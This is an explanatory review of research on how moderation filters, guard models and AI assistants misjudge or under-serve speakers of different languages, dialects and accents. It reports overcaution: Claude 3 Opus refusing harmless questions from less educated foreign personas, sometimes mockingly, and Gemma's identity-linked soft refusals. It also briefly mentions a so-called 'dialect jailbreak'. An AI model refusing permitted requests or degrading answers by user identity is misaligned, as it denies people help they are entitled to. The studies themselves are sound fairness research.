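Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, used both sets of tests to look for the two failures in the same language. They think the failures share a cause, which is that systems judge a message by its words and not by what it does. Their paper covers five openly available systems:

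- a keyword list that flags any message containing a listed offensive word
- a multilingual toxicity classifier
- Qwen3Guard in a small version (0.6 billion parameters) and a larger one (8 billion), a guard model with reported coverage of 119 languages
- PolyGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard model whose 17 training languages include all eleven in the test.

The test in each language used two sets of messages. The first contained 882 to 973 harmless messages that resemble hate, such as neutral mentions of a group, denunciations of hate and harmless swearing. In most languages, the guard models were tested on a random sample of at least 418 of these. The second set contained 138 to 145 messages of *implicit hate*, which have no slurs, profanity or explicit insults, such as a statement that some group belongs in a zoo. The test is deliberately hard, and error rates on ordinary messages would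 be much lower.

The table gives the share of harmless messages flagged, then the share of implicit hate missed. "Nine languages" means English, Mandarin, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, German, Portuguese, French and Polish.

| System | Nine languages | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 14–53% / 54–85% | 4% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 39–62% / 19–54% | 44% / 52% | 58% / 19% |
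| Qwen3Guard, small | 40–50% / 15–42% | 43% / 50% | 23% / 72% |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 23–31% / 9–24% | 29% / 63% | 20% / 77% |
| PolyGuard | 59–65% / 1–6% | 69% / 16% | 57% / 40% |

No system kept both error rates below 20 percent in any language. To check whether the task was impossible, Sabadin and colleagues compared the systems with the native speakers who had individually labelled the same messages. They calculated each annotator's *balanced accuracy*, the average of the shares of hateful and harmless messages that the person labelled correctly. They compared this with each system's AUC, which equals balanced accuracy when a system gives only yes-or-no answers. The comparison favours the systems, because AUC reflects their whole ranking, while each annotator made a single decision per message.

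In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was reliably worse than the annotators. PolyGuard's best result was an AUC of 0.87 in English, where annotators scored 0.99. Three of the four exceptions were in French, but the standard was low because the annotators had called 55 percent of the harmless French messages hateful.

For the two simpler systems, differences between languages were mostly trade-offs between flagging harmless messages and missing hate. The keyword list flagged more harmless messages and missed less hate in languages where it contained more of the relevant words. Its two error rates had a correlation of −0.91 across languages. The toxicity classifier showed a similar pattern for a different reason. Its typical score for harmless messages was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a single threshold of 0.5 was lenient in French and strict in Portuguese.

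### How large a gap chance can produce

One language in a table of eleven must rank last, even if the system serves all of them equally well. Sabadin and colleagues simulated how far apart the best and worst languages would be in that case.

Suppose a system's true error rate is 10 percent in every language and a researcher tests 100 messages in each. The measured rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

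√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

With ten languages, chance alone will put the highest and lowest results about 3.1 standard deviations apart on average. The expected gap is therefore around 9 points, and the simulation gave 9.2. Testing 400 messages per language only halves the gap, to 4.6 points. With twenty languages and 50 messages in each, it rises to 15.5 points.

The usual way to express such uncertainty, resampling the data many times and reporting the range of results, works badly for the best-minus-worst gap. Because this gap can never be negative, the intervals never included zero when the true gap was zero. When the true gap was 10 points, intervals that should have contained it 95 percent of the time did so only 64 to 76 percent of the time.

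The researchers instead recommend shuffling the results among the languages to see what gaps arise by chance. They shuffled whole templates (sentences with a blank for a group's name) rather than single messages, because a system that fails on a template about one group will often fail on it about another. The implicit-hate set has only about 20 templates per language, which made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as it would have been with independent messages.

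The simulation also estimates how many messages a test needs. If the baseline error rate is 10 percent, about 200 independent messages per language give an 80 percent chance of detecting one language with an error rate 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 per language.

### Arabic and romanised Hindi

PolyGuard's results in Arabic come closest in this study to combining over-flagging with missed hate. It flagged 69.0 percent of harmless Arabic messages, more than in any other language, and missed 15.9 percent of the implicit hate. In the nine languages other than Arabic and romanised Hindi, it missed between 0.7 and 5.7 percent.

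PolyGuard missed more hate in Arabic, but these data don't establish that it also flagged harmless Arabic messages more often. Leaving out Hindi, the gap in misses between the best and worst languages was 15.1 points, compared with 8.4 expected by chance (p = 0.003). The spread in over-flagging across all eleven languages was 12.3 points, close to the 12.6 or so expected by chance. German's over-flagging rate, 65.4 percent, was close behind Arabic's.

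Changing the threshold would not solve the problem, because PolyGuard's AUC was only 0.59 in Arabic, compared with at least 0.77 in the nine other languages. Native speakers classified the messages with a balanced accuracy of 0.86, so the messages were readable.

The results for romanised Hindi show how a single measure can hide poor service. The test messages use Latin letters, as many people do when writing Hindi online, but the keyword list has its Hindi words in Devanagari, so the list flagged no harmless messages and missed all the implicit hate. All three guard models also flagged fewer harmless messages in romanised Hindi than in any other language, while missing more hate. An audit that reported only false-positive rates would make Hindi speakers look like the best-treated group.

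The guard models don't yet over-flag romanised Hindi, but an attempt to make them catch more hate could change that. Their AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing, so a threshold low enough to catch nearly all the hate would probably flag nearly all the harmless messages too. The toxicity classifier, whose AUC was only 0.64, missed just 19 percent of the hate but flagged 58 percent of the harmless messages.

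Larger models did not close these gaps. Across the nine better-served languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both the larger Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard. In Arabic the AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 0.54. From the small Qwen3Guard to the larger one, false flags in English fell from 41 to 26 percent and misses fell from 15 to 9 percent. In Arabic, false flags fell from 43 to 29 percent but misses rose from 50 to 63 percent, so the errors mostly shifted from one kind to the other.

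All three authors have a commercial interest in the subject. Sabadin and Harding founded Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations, and Kingston advises it. The paper argues that detection should focus on behaviour, such as asking a child to keep a secret, rather than on vocabulary. The authors did not test a Tuteliq product, and they released their code and the result for each message, so others can check the error rates. But they have not tested the claim that would help the company most, that a behaviour-based system would treat languages more equally.

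The test messages are also limited because they are short, artificial sentences. The versions in different languages match by type but are not translations of each other, so some of the differences between languages may come from how people wrote the messages. Developers built the guard models to judge requests to an AI assistant, not social media posts, and HateCheck has been public long enough that some systems may have been trained on it. None of the eleven languages has very little training data, so the study may understate the gaps that speakers of smaller languages face.

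Measuring by language also leaves some doubt about who is harmed. Hateful messages in Arabic will mostly reach people who read Arabic, but in these tests they attack protected groups, not Arabic speakers as such. Arabic-speaking members of those groups would suffer most from both errors.

### Commercial services and the groups people write about

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) compared how five commercial moderation services handled text about eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, female, Jewish, Latinx, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people. Between March and August 2024, they sent the services more than five million queries, using four English datasets. Two of the datasets, Civil Comments and HateXplain, contain mostly explicit hate. The other two, ToxiGen and SBIC, focus on implicit hate, and part of ToxiGen is machine-generated.

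The table gives the false-positive rate and then the miss rate.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 7% / 52% | 13% / 25% |
| Google Natural Language | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 39% / 36% | 50% / 22% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 16% / 64% | 32% / 42% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 6% / 33% | 9% / 53% |
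| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 1% / 75% | 22% / 55% |

The ToxiGen test used equal numbers of hateful and harmless messages, so OpenAI's two error rates imply an accuracy of about 81 percent. The paper reports 70 percent, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong.

On three of the four datasets, Microsoft's service made both errors more often than Amazon's. A platform's choice of supplier could therefore leave its users both flagged more often and less protected. Error rates depended as much on the dataset as on the supplier. Jigsaw's Perspective missed 21 percent of the hate in Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw published, and 75 percent in ToxiGen.

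The evidence about groups is less complete. Hartmann and colleagues tabulate both error rates for each service, but for each group only a version of AUC calculated on the group's messages mixed with an equal number drawn from the whole dataset. A low score could therefore come from false flags, misses or both. The pattern across groups also changes between services and datasets. In ToxiGen, OpenAI scored 93 percent on messages about disabled people, its highest score for any group, while Google scored 41 percent.

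In the text, the researchers report that the services tended to over-flag content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, and to miss hate against disabled, Asian and Latinx people. These are largely different groups, but LGBTQIA+ people seem the most likely to have faced both problems, because the services also missed implicit hate against them especially often. Readers can't tell how large either problem was without the rates of wrongly flagged content and missed hate for that group, measured on the same service and dataset.

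Google's result for Jewish people shows why both rates matter. ToxiGen had 200 hateful and 200 harmless messages about Jewish people, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 at its default setting. It therefore missed at most 15 of the hateful messages but wrongly flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones, so it could hardly distinguish the two kinds.

Two further experiments suggest that the services make these errors because they rely on identity terms. In the first, the researchers swapped one identity term for another in neutral sentences, such as "gay" for "straight", and compared the scores. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised hate scores in every service, while terms for Latinx people often lowered them. In the second, they estimated how much each word contributed to wrong decisions. Words such as "gay" and "jews" often caused harmless messages to be flagged, and positive words such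 as "lucky" and "health" helped hateful messages pass. A system that relies on identity terms will tend to flag people who discuss their own group and miss hate that doesn't name the group.

Two of the researchers also read about 2,000 of the errors. They thought that 2 to 13 percent of the apparent false flags, depending on the service, were hateful, and that 7 to 12 percent of the apparent misses were not. The labels are therefore still human judgments, and Sabadin and colleagues cite research by Sap and colleagues showing that such judgments can vary with an annotator's beliefs about race.

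These results describe the services as they were in 2024. Perspective will stop operating after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and found that Jigsaw had retrained the model without giving researchers a way to keep using an earlier version. When another team rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49 percent. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can study its past behaviour after it closes.

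The other four services may also have changed. Amazon and Microsoft did not publish a date for the models behind their services tested in the 2024 audit, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the same models are still in use.

### Text written by members of a group

Most of the messages in these tests are about a group. The clearest recent comparison of text written by a group's members comes from emotion detection, which companies use in areas such as mental health and hiring. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) studied 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of them with many features of African American English (AAE). For those tweets, they used only the judgments of African American annotators who speak the dialect.

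SpanEmo, a popular emotion detector, wrongly found anger in 25 percent of tweets with few or no features of African American English (AAE) and in 60 percent of those with many. GPT-4o-mini wrongly found anger 2.8 times as often in AAE tweets, and it missed joy in them four times as often.

These two errors concern different emotions, so they do not amount to a double failure. For joy alone, GPT-4o-mini missed more cases in AAE but also wrongly detected it less often, which is a trade-off. Overall, the model was less likely to label AAE as joyful and more likely to label it as angry. This could still harm the same person twice if, for example, an employer screened for anger while a well-being service looked for signs of improvement, but Dorn and colleagues did not study such uses.

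The AAE labels also come from only three people, and a single person labelled about a quarter of the AAE tweets. The tweets date from 2010 to 2014. The researchers counted an emotion as present whenever SpanEmo gave it a score of at least 0.05, and a higher threshold might have reduced the false anger in both groups. Even so, using annotators who know the dialect is an improvement on most earlier tests. The models tended to agree more with the other annotators than with the AAE speakers, which suggests that conventional labels would have hidden part of the problem.

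Detectors of AI-generated text raise a similar concern for non-native writers. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that several detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. Many detectors flag text whose words are easy to predict, and people writing in a second language often use common words and simple phrases.

A later test found a much smaller gap in the same direction. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four open detectors on a large collection of human writing that included about 4,000 essays by American students still learning English and 4,000 by other students. The authors work at Superhuman, the company behind the writing tool Grammarly. Desklib, the most accurate detector on these essays, had a recall of 77 percent for English learners and 85 percent for the others. The other three detectors had gaps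 of 2 to 6 points.

If recall means the share of human-written essays that a detector recognised as human, as Basu and colleagues interpret it, Desklib wrongly flagged 23 percent of English learners' essays and 15 percent of the others. However, they also say they evaluated only human-written text, and precision should then be 100 percent under that definition, but it is lower. The figures therefore support the 2023 finding only weakly and do not update it precisely. They also come from older or smaller open detectors, so we cannot infer from them how current commercial products perform.

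Three of the four detectors also had clearly lower recall for AAE than for standard American English. Desklib's recall was 20 percent for AAE and 35 percent for standard American English. The two samples came from different sources, so subject matter or length could explain some of the difference. In the student essays, where everyone did a similar kind of writing, all four detectors had slightly higher recall for Black students than for white students, so comparisons by dialect and by race can lead to different conclusions.

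Even if these detectors were proven to be biased against English learners, that would show only that the group is over-flagged. When a detector misses an AI-written essay, its author benefits, as a fraudster does when a fraud score misses them. Evidence that English learners are also under-served would have to come from elsewhere, such as the help they get from an AI tutor.

### From a score to a decision

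In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) built a small moderation system that allowed messages with low hate scores, flagged those with high scores, and sent the rest to human review. They set the thresholds on English messages, then tested 3,017 messages in English and in a mixture of Tamil and English. Both versions of each message had the same meaning and label.

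The outcome differed between the two language versions for about 27 percent of the messages. The system flagged 6.9 percent of harmless messages in English and 10.4 percent in the mixed Tamil-English version, but the share of hateful messages it allowed fell from 4.0 to 1.1 percent. In this test, people who mix Tamil and English would face a trade-off, with more false flags but less hate passing automatically.

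Human review complicates that conclusion, because a hateful message in the review queue counts as neither caught nor missed in the study. The share of messages sent to reviewers rose from 13.8 percent in English to 29.7 percent in the mixed version and 63.7 percent in the all-Tamil version. If reviewers read Tamil well and work quickly, the higher review rate could protect people. If they don't, harmless posts could wait for approval while hateful ones stay up, and the same users could suffer both failures.

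The experiment includes no reviewers, so it can't distinguish these possibilities. Its mixed-language messages are also machine-generated, and the researchers removed about a quarter of the first batch because of poor quality or changed meaning. The result also depends on the detector. With another model, false flags on harmless messages rose from 2.9 to 43.6 percent, although misses again fell.

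Platforms also differ in what they do after a flag. Hartmann, Oueslati and their co-authors list deleting the post, holding it temporarily, putting it behind an age barrier, adding a warning label and not recommending it. They also note that Jigsaw advises against leaving moderation entirely to Perspective. At a false-positive rate of 20 percent, one site might delete a fifth of a group's harmless posts while another only sends them to a moderator. Researchers can use labelled messages to measure a model's errors under known conditions, but they need evidence from the platform to find out which posts it removed and which threats it left up.

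## Experiments that vary who is asking an AI assistant

Tests on labelled messages measure a filter's mistakes, but not how well an assistant answers the requests that get through. To measure that, researchers send an assistant the same request several times and change only who appears to be asking. They might write it in AAE and then in standard American English, record it in two accents, translate it, or add a line describing the user. If the request is harmless, a refusal may be a false flag and a wrong answer is poor service, so researchers can look for both failures in the same group with one experiment.

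This kind of experiment is older than chatbots. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes the "matched guise" method of the 1960s, in which people rated recordings of one speaker saying the same phrase in different accents. Any difference in the ratings had to come from the accent.

It is hard to change only the dialect of a written text. Harvey and colleagues examined a set of AAE tweets that earlier audits had used, each paired with a "translation" into standard English. The crowdworkers who wrote the translations had instructions to keep most swear words but often removed them. Harvey and colleagues found more common swear words in the AAE tweet than in its translation in over 10 percent of the pairs. A model that responds badly to the AAE version may be reacting to the swearing.

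Researchers often count it as a refusal both when an assistant calls a chemistry question dangerous and when it asks the user to repeat the question. The first response flags the question, while the second fails to help without flagging anything. Counting both as refusals matters a great deal for the two studies that disagree most.

### Both failures in Claude 3 Opus

The clearest case of both failures in one assistant comes from *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024). The researchers gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions, 1,000 from the science exam set SciQ and 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

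The researchers pasted a short biography of the supposed user above each question. One user was Dr. Sharon Williams, a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston. Another was Alexei, from a small Russian village, who had little schooling and liked fishing and old cars. The researchers also asked every question without a biography, as a control. The table shows how often the models declined to choose an answer.

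| Supposed user | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| American, highly educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| American, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| Foreign, highly educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

Claude refused less educated foreign users three times as often as it refused users with no profile. Neither trait had this effect alone, so an audit of less educated Americans, or of foreigners with doctorates, would have found nothing unusual.

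Claude's answers also got worse. In one comparison, the researchers wrote pairs of biographies with very similar language and identical hobbies, so that only the education differed. Claude answered 95.6 percent of the science questions correctly with no biography, 94.8 percent for a highly educated Iranian, and 69.3 percent for a less educated Iranian. The figures were 94.1 percent for a highly educated American and 91.7 percent for a less educated one.

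A refused question also counts as a question not answered correctly, so one error could be counted twice. Refusals probably don't explain the whole drop in accuracy, because Claude's accuracy for the less educated Iranian was 26 points below the control, while its refusal rate for less educated foreigners in general was only 7 points above the control. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues don't give a refusal rate for the Iranian biography on the science questions, and it could have been well above the average.

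GPT-4 almost never refused, so its accuracy is easier to interpret. In a test with less educated users from the United States, Iran and China, its science score fell from about 96 percent to between 93 and 94 percent, but it showed no significant differences in the closely matched pairs. Llama's science score fell from 89 percent to between 66 and 77 percent with all four matched biographies, including the highly educated American's, so something other than the user's education was lowering its score.

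Some of Claude's refusals were plainly false flags. When a less educated user asked which radioactive process nuclear power plants use, Claude replied that answering would be "illegal and unethical", though it answered everyone else correctly. It also avoided questions about anatomy, drugs, Judaism and the September 11 attacks when less educated users from Iran or Russia asked them. Other refusals were merely unhelpful, as when Claude declined a question about ovulation because the topic had nothing to do with the user's interests, such as fishing and folk music. Poole-Dayan and colleagues did not count the two kinds separately, so we don't know how much of the 10.9 percent was over-flagging.

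The researchers read the refusals for tone and judged 43.74 percent of Claude's responses to less educated users condescending, patronising or mocking, against less than 1 percent for highly educated users. In several of the published examples, Claude seems to have mistaken the user's biography for its own, and it answers as the villager, in the first person and in broken English. If so, part of the effect comes from accidental role-play, which seems likely when a first-person biography is pasted above a question.

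Another problem with the biographies is that Alexei's is written in broken English, so the models received both a statement about his education and a sample of his writing. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the generated biographies were caricatures and that people don't normally introduce themselves this way. They chose the design partly because features like ChatGPT's memory store details about users and bring them into later conversations.

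All three models are now several generations old. The experiment is good evidence that an assistant can fail the same group in both ways, but we can infer little from it about how often current assistants do so.

### A study that found the reverse

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tried to separate what users say about themselves from how they write. They tested two newer open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, on 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. A typical one began "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of", and the model had to respond in one sentence.

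The experiment paired each fragment with six instructions. In three of them, the user claimed to be a White, Black or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Of the other three, one used AAE, one used Singlish (the everyday English of Singapore), and one used plain English with no profile. The experiment produced more than 24,000 responses.

Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse the user who said he was Black than the one who said he was White. When the instruction was in AAE or Singlish and stated no identity, the estimated refusal probability fell to almost zero. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak" and conclude that users get better results by sounding like members of a group than by saying they belong to it.

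The raw counts support a weaker conclusion. Gemma failed to complete 1,743 of the prompts, but only 38 of those failures were explicit refusals, and the stated White profile had the most, with 15. The other 1,705 were what the researchers call soft refusals, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. They fell on the six versions as follows:

| Version of the instruction | Soft refusals | Share of 2,219 prompts |
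|---|---|---|
| States that the user is Black | 630 | 28% |
| States that the user is White or Singaporean (two versions together) | 848 | 19% on average |
| AAE, no profile | 116 | 5% |
| Plain English, no profile | 95 | 4% |
| Singlish, no profile | 16 | 1% |

AAE did slightly worse than plain English, so most of the fall from 28 to 5 percent seems to come from removing the profile rather than adding the dialect. Only Singlish did clearly better than plain English.

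I also doubt that these failures were false flags. The prompts were incomplete sentences, so asking for the rest is a natural mistake. Haq and Saldías attribute the soft refusals to safety guardrails that react to identity, because Gemma completed 706 of the fragments under some versions and not under others. That shows the profile made a difference, but it could have done so by making the task less clear. I would count the result as worse service for a user who says he is Black, but not as proof of over-flagging.

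The dialect prompts also got less filtered answers. Haq and Saldías used an automatic classifier to score how negatively each answer portrayed its subject, and compared each answer with the original Wikipedia sentence. Answers to AAE and Singlish prompts were slightly more negative than answers to plain English ones, by 0.006 and 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a fragment about Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman, users who stated a Black or Singaporean identity got vague phrases such as "legal trouble", while answers to the dialect prompts mentioned his conviction and prison term.

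A user who wanted facts would prefer the blunter answer, so this is not obviously a loss of protection. None of the fragments asked for anything dangerous, either. Haq and Saldías treat the result as a dilemma. They leave it to later research to test whether dialect also gets truly harmful requests past a model's safeguards.

### How much the two studies really disagree

Both studies found that a stated profile can make an assistant less willing to answer. They disagree about style, but less than they appear to. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' highly educated foreign users included an astrophysicist whose biography was deliberately written in imperfect English. Claude's refusal rate for that group was 3.77 percent, almost the same as with no profile. Unusual English didn't seem to cause refusals unless the user also appeared uneducated.

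The tasks also differed. A multiple-choice question has a right answer, which a model can fail to give even when it is capable of doing so. Haq and Saldías used sentence fragments, which have many acceptable endings, and judged quality by resemblance to Wikipedia. A model could write a fluent, Wikipedia-like sentence for an AAE speaker and still get that speaker's exam question wrong.

The AAE condition uses a single opening line, which begins "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", followed by a fragment in standard English. The researchers drafted it with the help of a language model and checked it against linguistic descriptions of AAE. Repeating the line 2,219 times gives a precise estimate for that line, but no information about other ways of writing AAE. Synthetic dialect may also be easier for models to handle than dialect written by people. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational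 African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) cites an experiment in which AAE written by people lowered models' reasoning scores considerably more than AAE features inserted by rule.

Finally, the refusal effect in each study comes from a single model. GPT-4 and Llama refused less educated foreigners no more often than users with no profile, and Qwen refused nobody. These results are not a good basis for claiming that assistants in general refuse disadvantaged users more often, or that writing in a dialect gets people past the safeguards. Any such claim has to specify the model, the task and how the user's identity was conveyed.

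### Worse answers without a refusal

The evidence for worse answers is broader, and most of it involves no refusal. Harvey and colleagues audited Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Their audit is valuable because it tested a product that people use. They took questions that Amazon had suggested or that shoppers had asked, and used software to rewrite them in five other varieties of English. They also made versions in lowercase, without punctuation or with typing errors, for a total of 720 prompts.

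Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to prompts in AAE, Indian English and Singaporean English than to prompts in standard American English. Typing errors made the gaps larger. Many of the errors came from prompts that omitted "is" or "are", which is common in AAE and Singaporean English. When questions about a specific product included the verb, Rufus answered 6 out of 108 incorrectly. When otherwise identical questions omitted it, Rufus responded to 25 out of 36 (69 percent) by searching for other products instead of answering.

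That is a large difference from one missing word, and Harvey and colleagues think Amazon could fix much of it by training Rufus on the pattern. But the result only covers text that follows the grammar of AAE, because the software doesn't reproduce a dialect's vocabulary. Real speakers might also leave out the verb less often when they type a question to a shop.

The gap also appears on harder questions. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, converted 2,850 exam questions and 1,333 logic problems into AAE and gave both versions to seven models. On the AAE versions, the models' average accuracy was lower by about 11 percentage points in social science, 10 in the humanities, 7 in science and mathematics, and 4 on the logic problems. GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest of the seven, dropped from 85 to 71 percent in social science.

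A language model converted the questions into African American English (AAE), and it may have changed what some of them meant. Native speakers rated a sample of the AAE at about 8 out of 10 for realism, and a test that converted the questions back found 93.7 percent agreement in meaning. Changes in meaning could explain some of the lost accuracy, but probably not all. The models tested are also from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may lose less accuracy.

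Zhou and colleagues also found that all seven models wrote simpler explanations for AAE questions. On a standard readability scale, where higher scores mean easier text, GPT-4 Turbo's explanations went from 40.5 to 48.5, roughly from college level towards the end of high school. Many readers would welcome an easier explanation, but these users hadn't asked for one, and the models also gave them more wrong answers.

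An assistant can also fail people by rewriting their words. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested how six open models would continue 17,479 real tweets in African American English (AAE). Given the first half of a tweet, every model assigned a higher probability to a standard English ending than to the AAE one. This may be partly because AAE spellings are rarer and therefore less predictable. A second test asked the models to choose the better ending, and the results varied more. Phi-4 chose standard English 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek-R1 split about evenly, and Gemma 3 chose the AAE ending 63 percent of the time.

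The same audit asked the models whether each tweet was positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, the answer changed for 13 to 48 percent of tweets when they were in standard English. These figures exclude tweets for which a model gave different labels to two AAE versions, so they mostly reflect the change of dialect. A company that uses such a model to sort customer complaints could misread one group of customers more often, though the audit doesn't establish which label was correct.

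De Timmerman and colleagues found evidence against one possible explanation, that models don't recognise AAE. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini to spot five grammatical features in 100 excerpts from recorded conversations between AAE speakers. With its reasoning mode on, Gemini scored up to 0.91 on a measure that penalises both missed features and false alarms, where 1 is perfect.

They then asked the models to continue the conversations. Between 5.0 and 7.5 percent of the generated turns contained any of the five features, compared with 14 percent of the speakers' actual next turns. Gemini produced the least AAE with its reasoning mode on, which was also the setting in which it detected AAE best. The human figure comes from only 100 turns, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Only one person rated the quality of the replies, a linguist who was not an AAE speaker.

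It isn't clear that a reply in mainstream English is bad service. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users found unrequested corrections of their writing hurtful. But De Timmerman and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers liked chatbots less as the chatbots used more AAE. Many people may want an assistant that understands their dialect, leaves their drafts alone and doesn't imitate them. The models' preference for standard English plausibly comes from training data that contains little AAE and reward models that score AAE lower.

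### Judging the speaker

Some experiments ask a model to assess the person instead of answering a question. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Chowdhury Abdullah describes a study with Rita Orji that gave ten open models the same sentences in standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The researchers then measured how strongly each model associated the writer, as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, with words such as "reliable" or "irresponsible". The study won a best paper award at the 2026 AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society.

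The experiment used 260 groups of sentences and produced more than half a million scores. Dalhousie News reports that the models could associate different dialects with different stereotypes. Including Nigerian varieties is useful because comparing African American English with standard American English can't separate a reaction to race from a reaction to a dialect's prestige.

Abdullah points out that the bias is in the probabilities a model gives to words, so ordinary checks of its finished text can miss it. But a biased probability harms someone only if it affects what a system writes or decides, and a landlord's screening tool might never use it. The study is a reason to test such tools for over-flagging, though it doesn't measure how many tenants they wrongly reject.

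Spoken assistants can also treat people differently because of their accents. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports on a University of Washington study of AI scoring in interviews and tests. Models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, even when everyone read the same script. For a job applicant, an undeserved low score has much the same effect as a false flag.

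Other tests suggest the effect depends on the task. *VIBE* (2026), which measures how much audio models' responses shift with the speaker's voice, found the largest accent differences when people asked for advice and the smallest when the model reviewed job candidates. The pattern held in a second set of recordings, though these came from only 24 speakers. A different response isn't necessarily a worse one, so *VIBE* alone doesn't show under-service.

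*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) did compare how helpful the answers were. Responses to speakers with Eastern European accents won only 31.6 percent of their comparisons and lost to every other accent. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, the gap between the best-served and worst-served accents was 0.59 points for LFM2-Audio but only 0.14 for Qwen3-Omni. In comparisons of respectfulness, 88 percent ended in a tie, so users would have had little reason to suspect that others were getting better help.

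### Garbled answers that pass for refusals

Changing the language can lower both the safety and the quality of an answer. In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested assistants in ten African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. A language model generated scenarios for each country, such as local political grievances, and harmless and harmful requests based on them. Native speakers checked the scenarios and labelled the requests. Each request exists in both English and the African language, so the local content stays the same when the language changes.

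Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the responses from 0 to 100. The table shows some of the average grades for how well the assistants handled risk and how well they wrote.

| Assistant | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
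| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

Every assistant did worse on both measures in the African languages. The best one lost 2 points on safety, while the small open models lost more than 40. This gap matters because people and organisations with little money are more likely to rely on the small models. The grader comes from the same family as the top-ranked assistant and may score it too highly, but that wouldn't explain why it does better in English.

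The weaker models often failed to help with harmful requests because their text was incomplete or unintelligible. Azime and colleagues call this *incidental non-assistance*. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in Wolof, clearly refuses 40, produces nonsense for 40 and helps with 20. A test that only checks whether the model helped would rate it 80 percent safe, although it recognised the danger at most 40 times. If its developer improved only its Wolof, some of the nonsense could turn into real help with harmful plans.

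Nonsense also distorts the results for harmless requests. If a test counted every unhelpful reply as a refusal, a model that can't write Wolof would appear too cautious in that language. The same weakness could therefore look like good safety on harmful requests and over-flagging on harmless ones. Automatic refusal detectors don't solve this. An existing multilingual detector, which did not cover African languages, scored below 70 out of 100 on the researchers' test, while one they trained on their own data scored above 90.

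In separate tests of guard models, Azime and colleagues found that some mostly over-flagged while others mostly missed harm. The assistants' safety grades, however, average results for harmless and harmful requests, so they show that speakers of these languages got weaker protection, worse help or both, but not whether the assistants also wrongly refused them more often.

### When a flag leads to a weaker model

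Over-flagging can directly cause under-service even when the system doesn't refuse a request. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the model's safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model. A user whose harmless request triggers such a safeguard still gets an answer, but probably a worse one.

Suppose the stronger model answers 90 percent of harmless requests correctly and the weaker one, which handles flagged requests, answers 70 percent correctly. If the safeguard wrongly flags 2 percent of one group's requests and 6 percent of another's, the first group gets correct answers 89.6 percent of the time and the second 88.8 percent. The second group is wrongly flagged three times as often, but auditors could easily miss the difference in average quality, which is less than one point, and they would find no difference if they counted only refusals.

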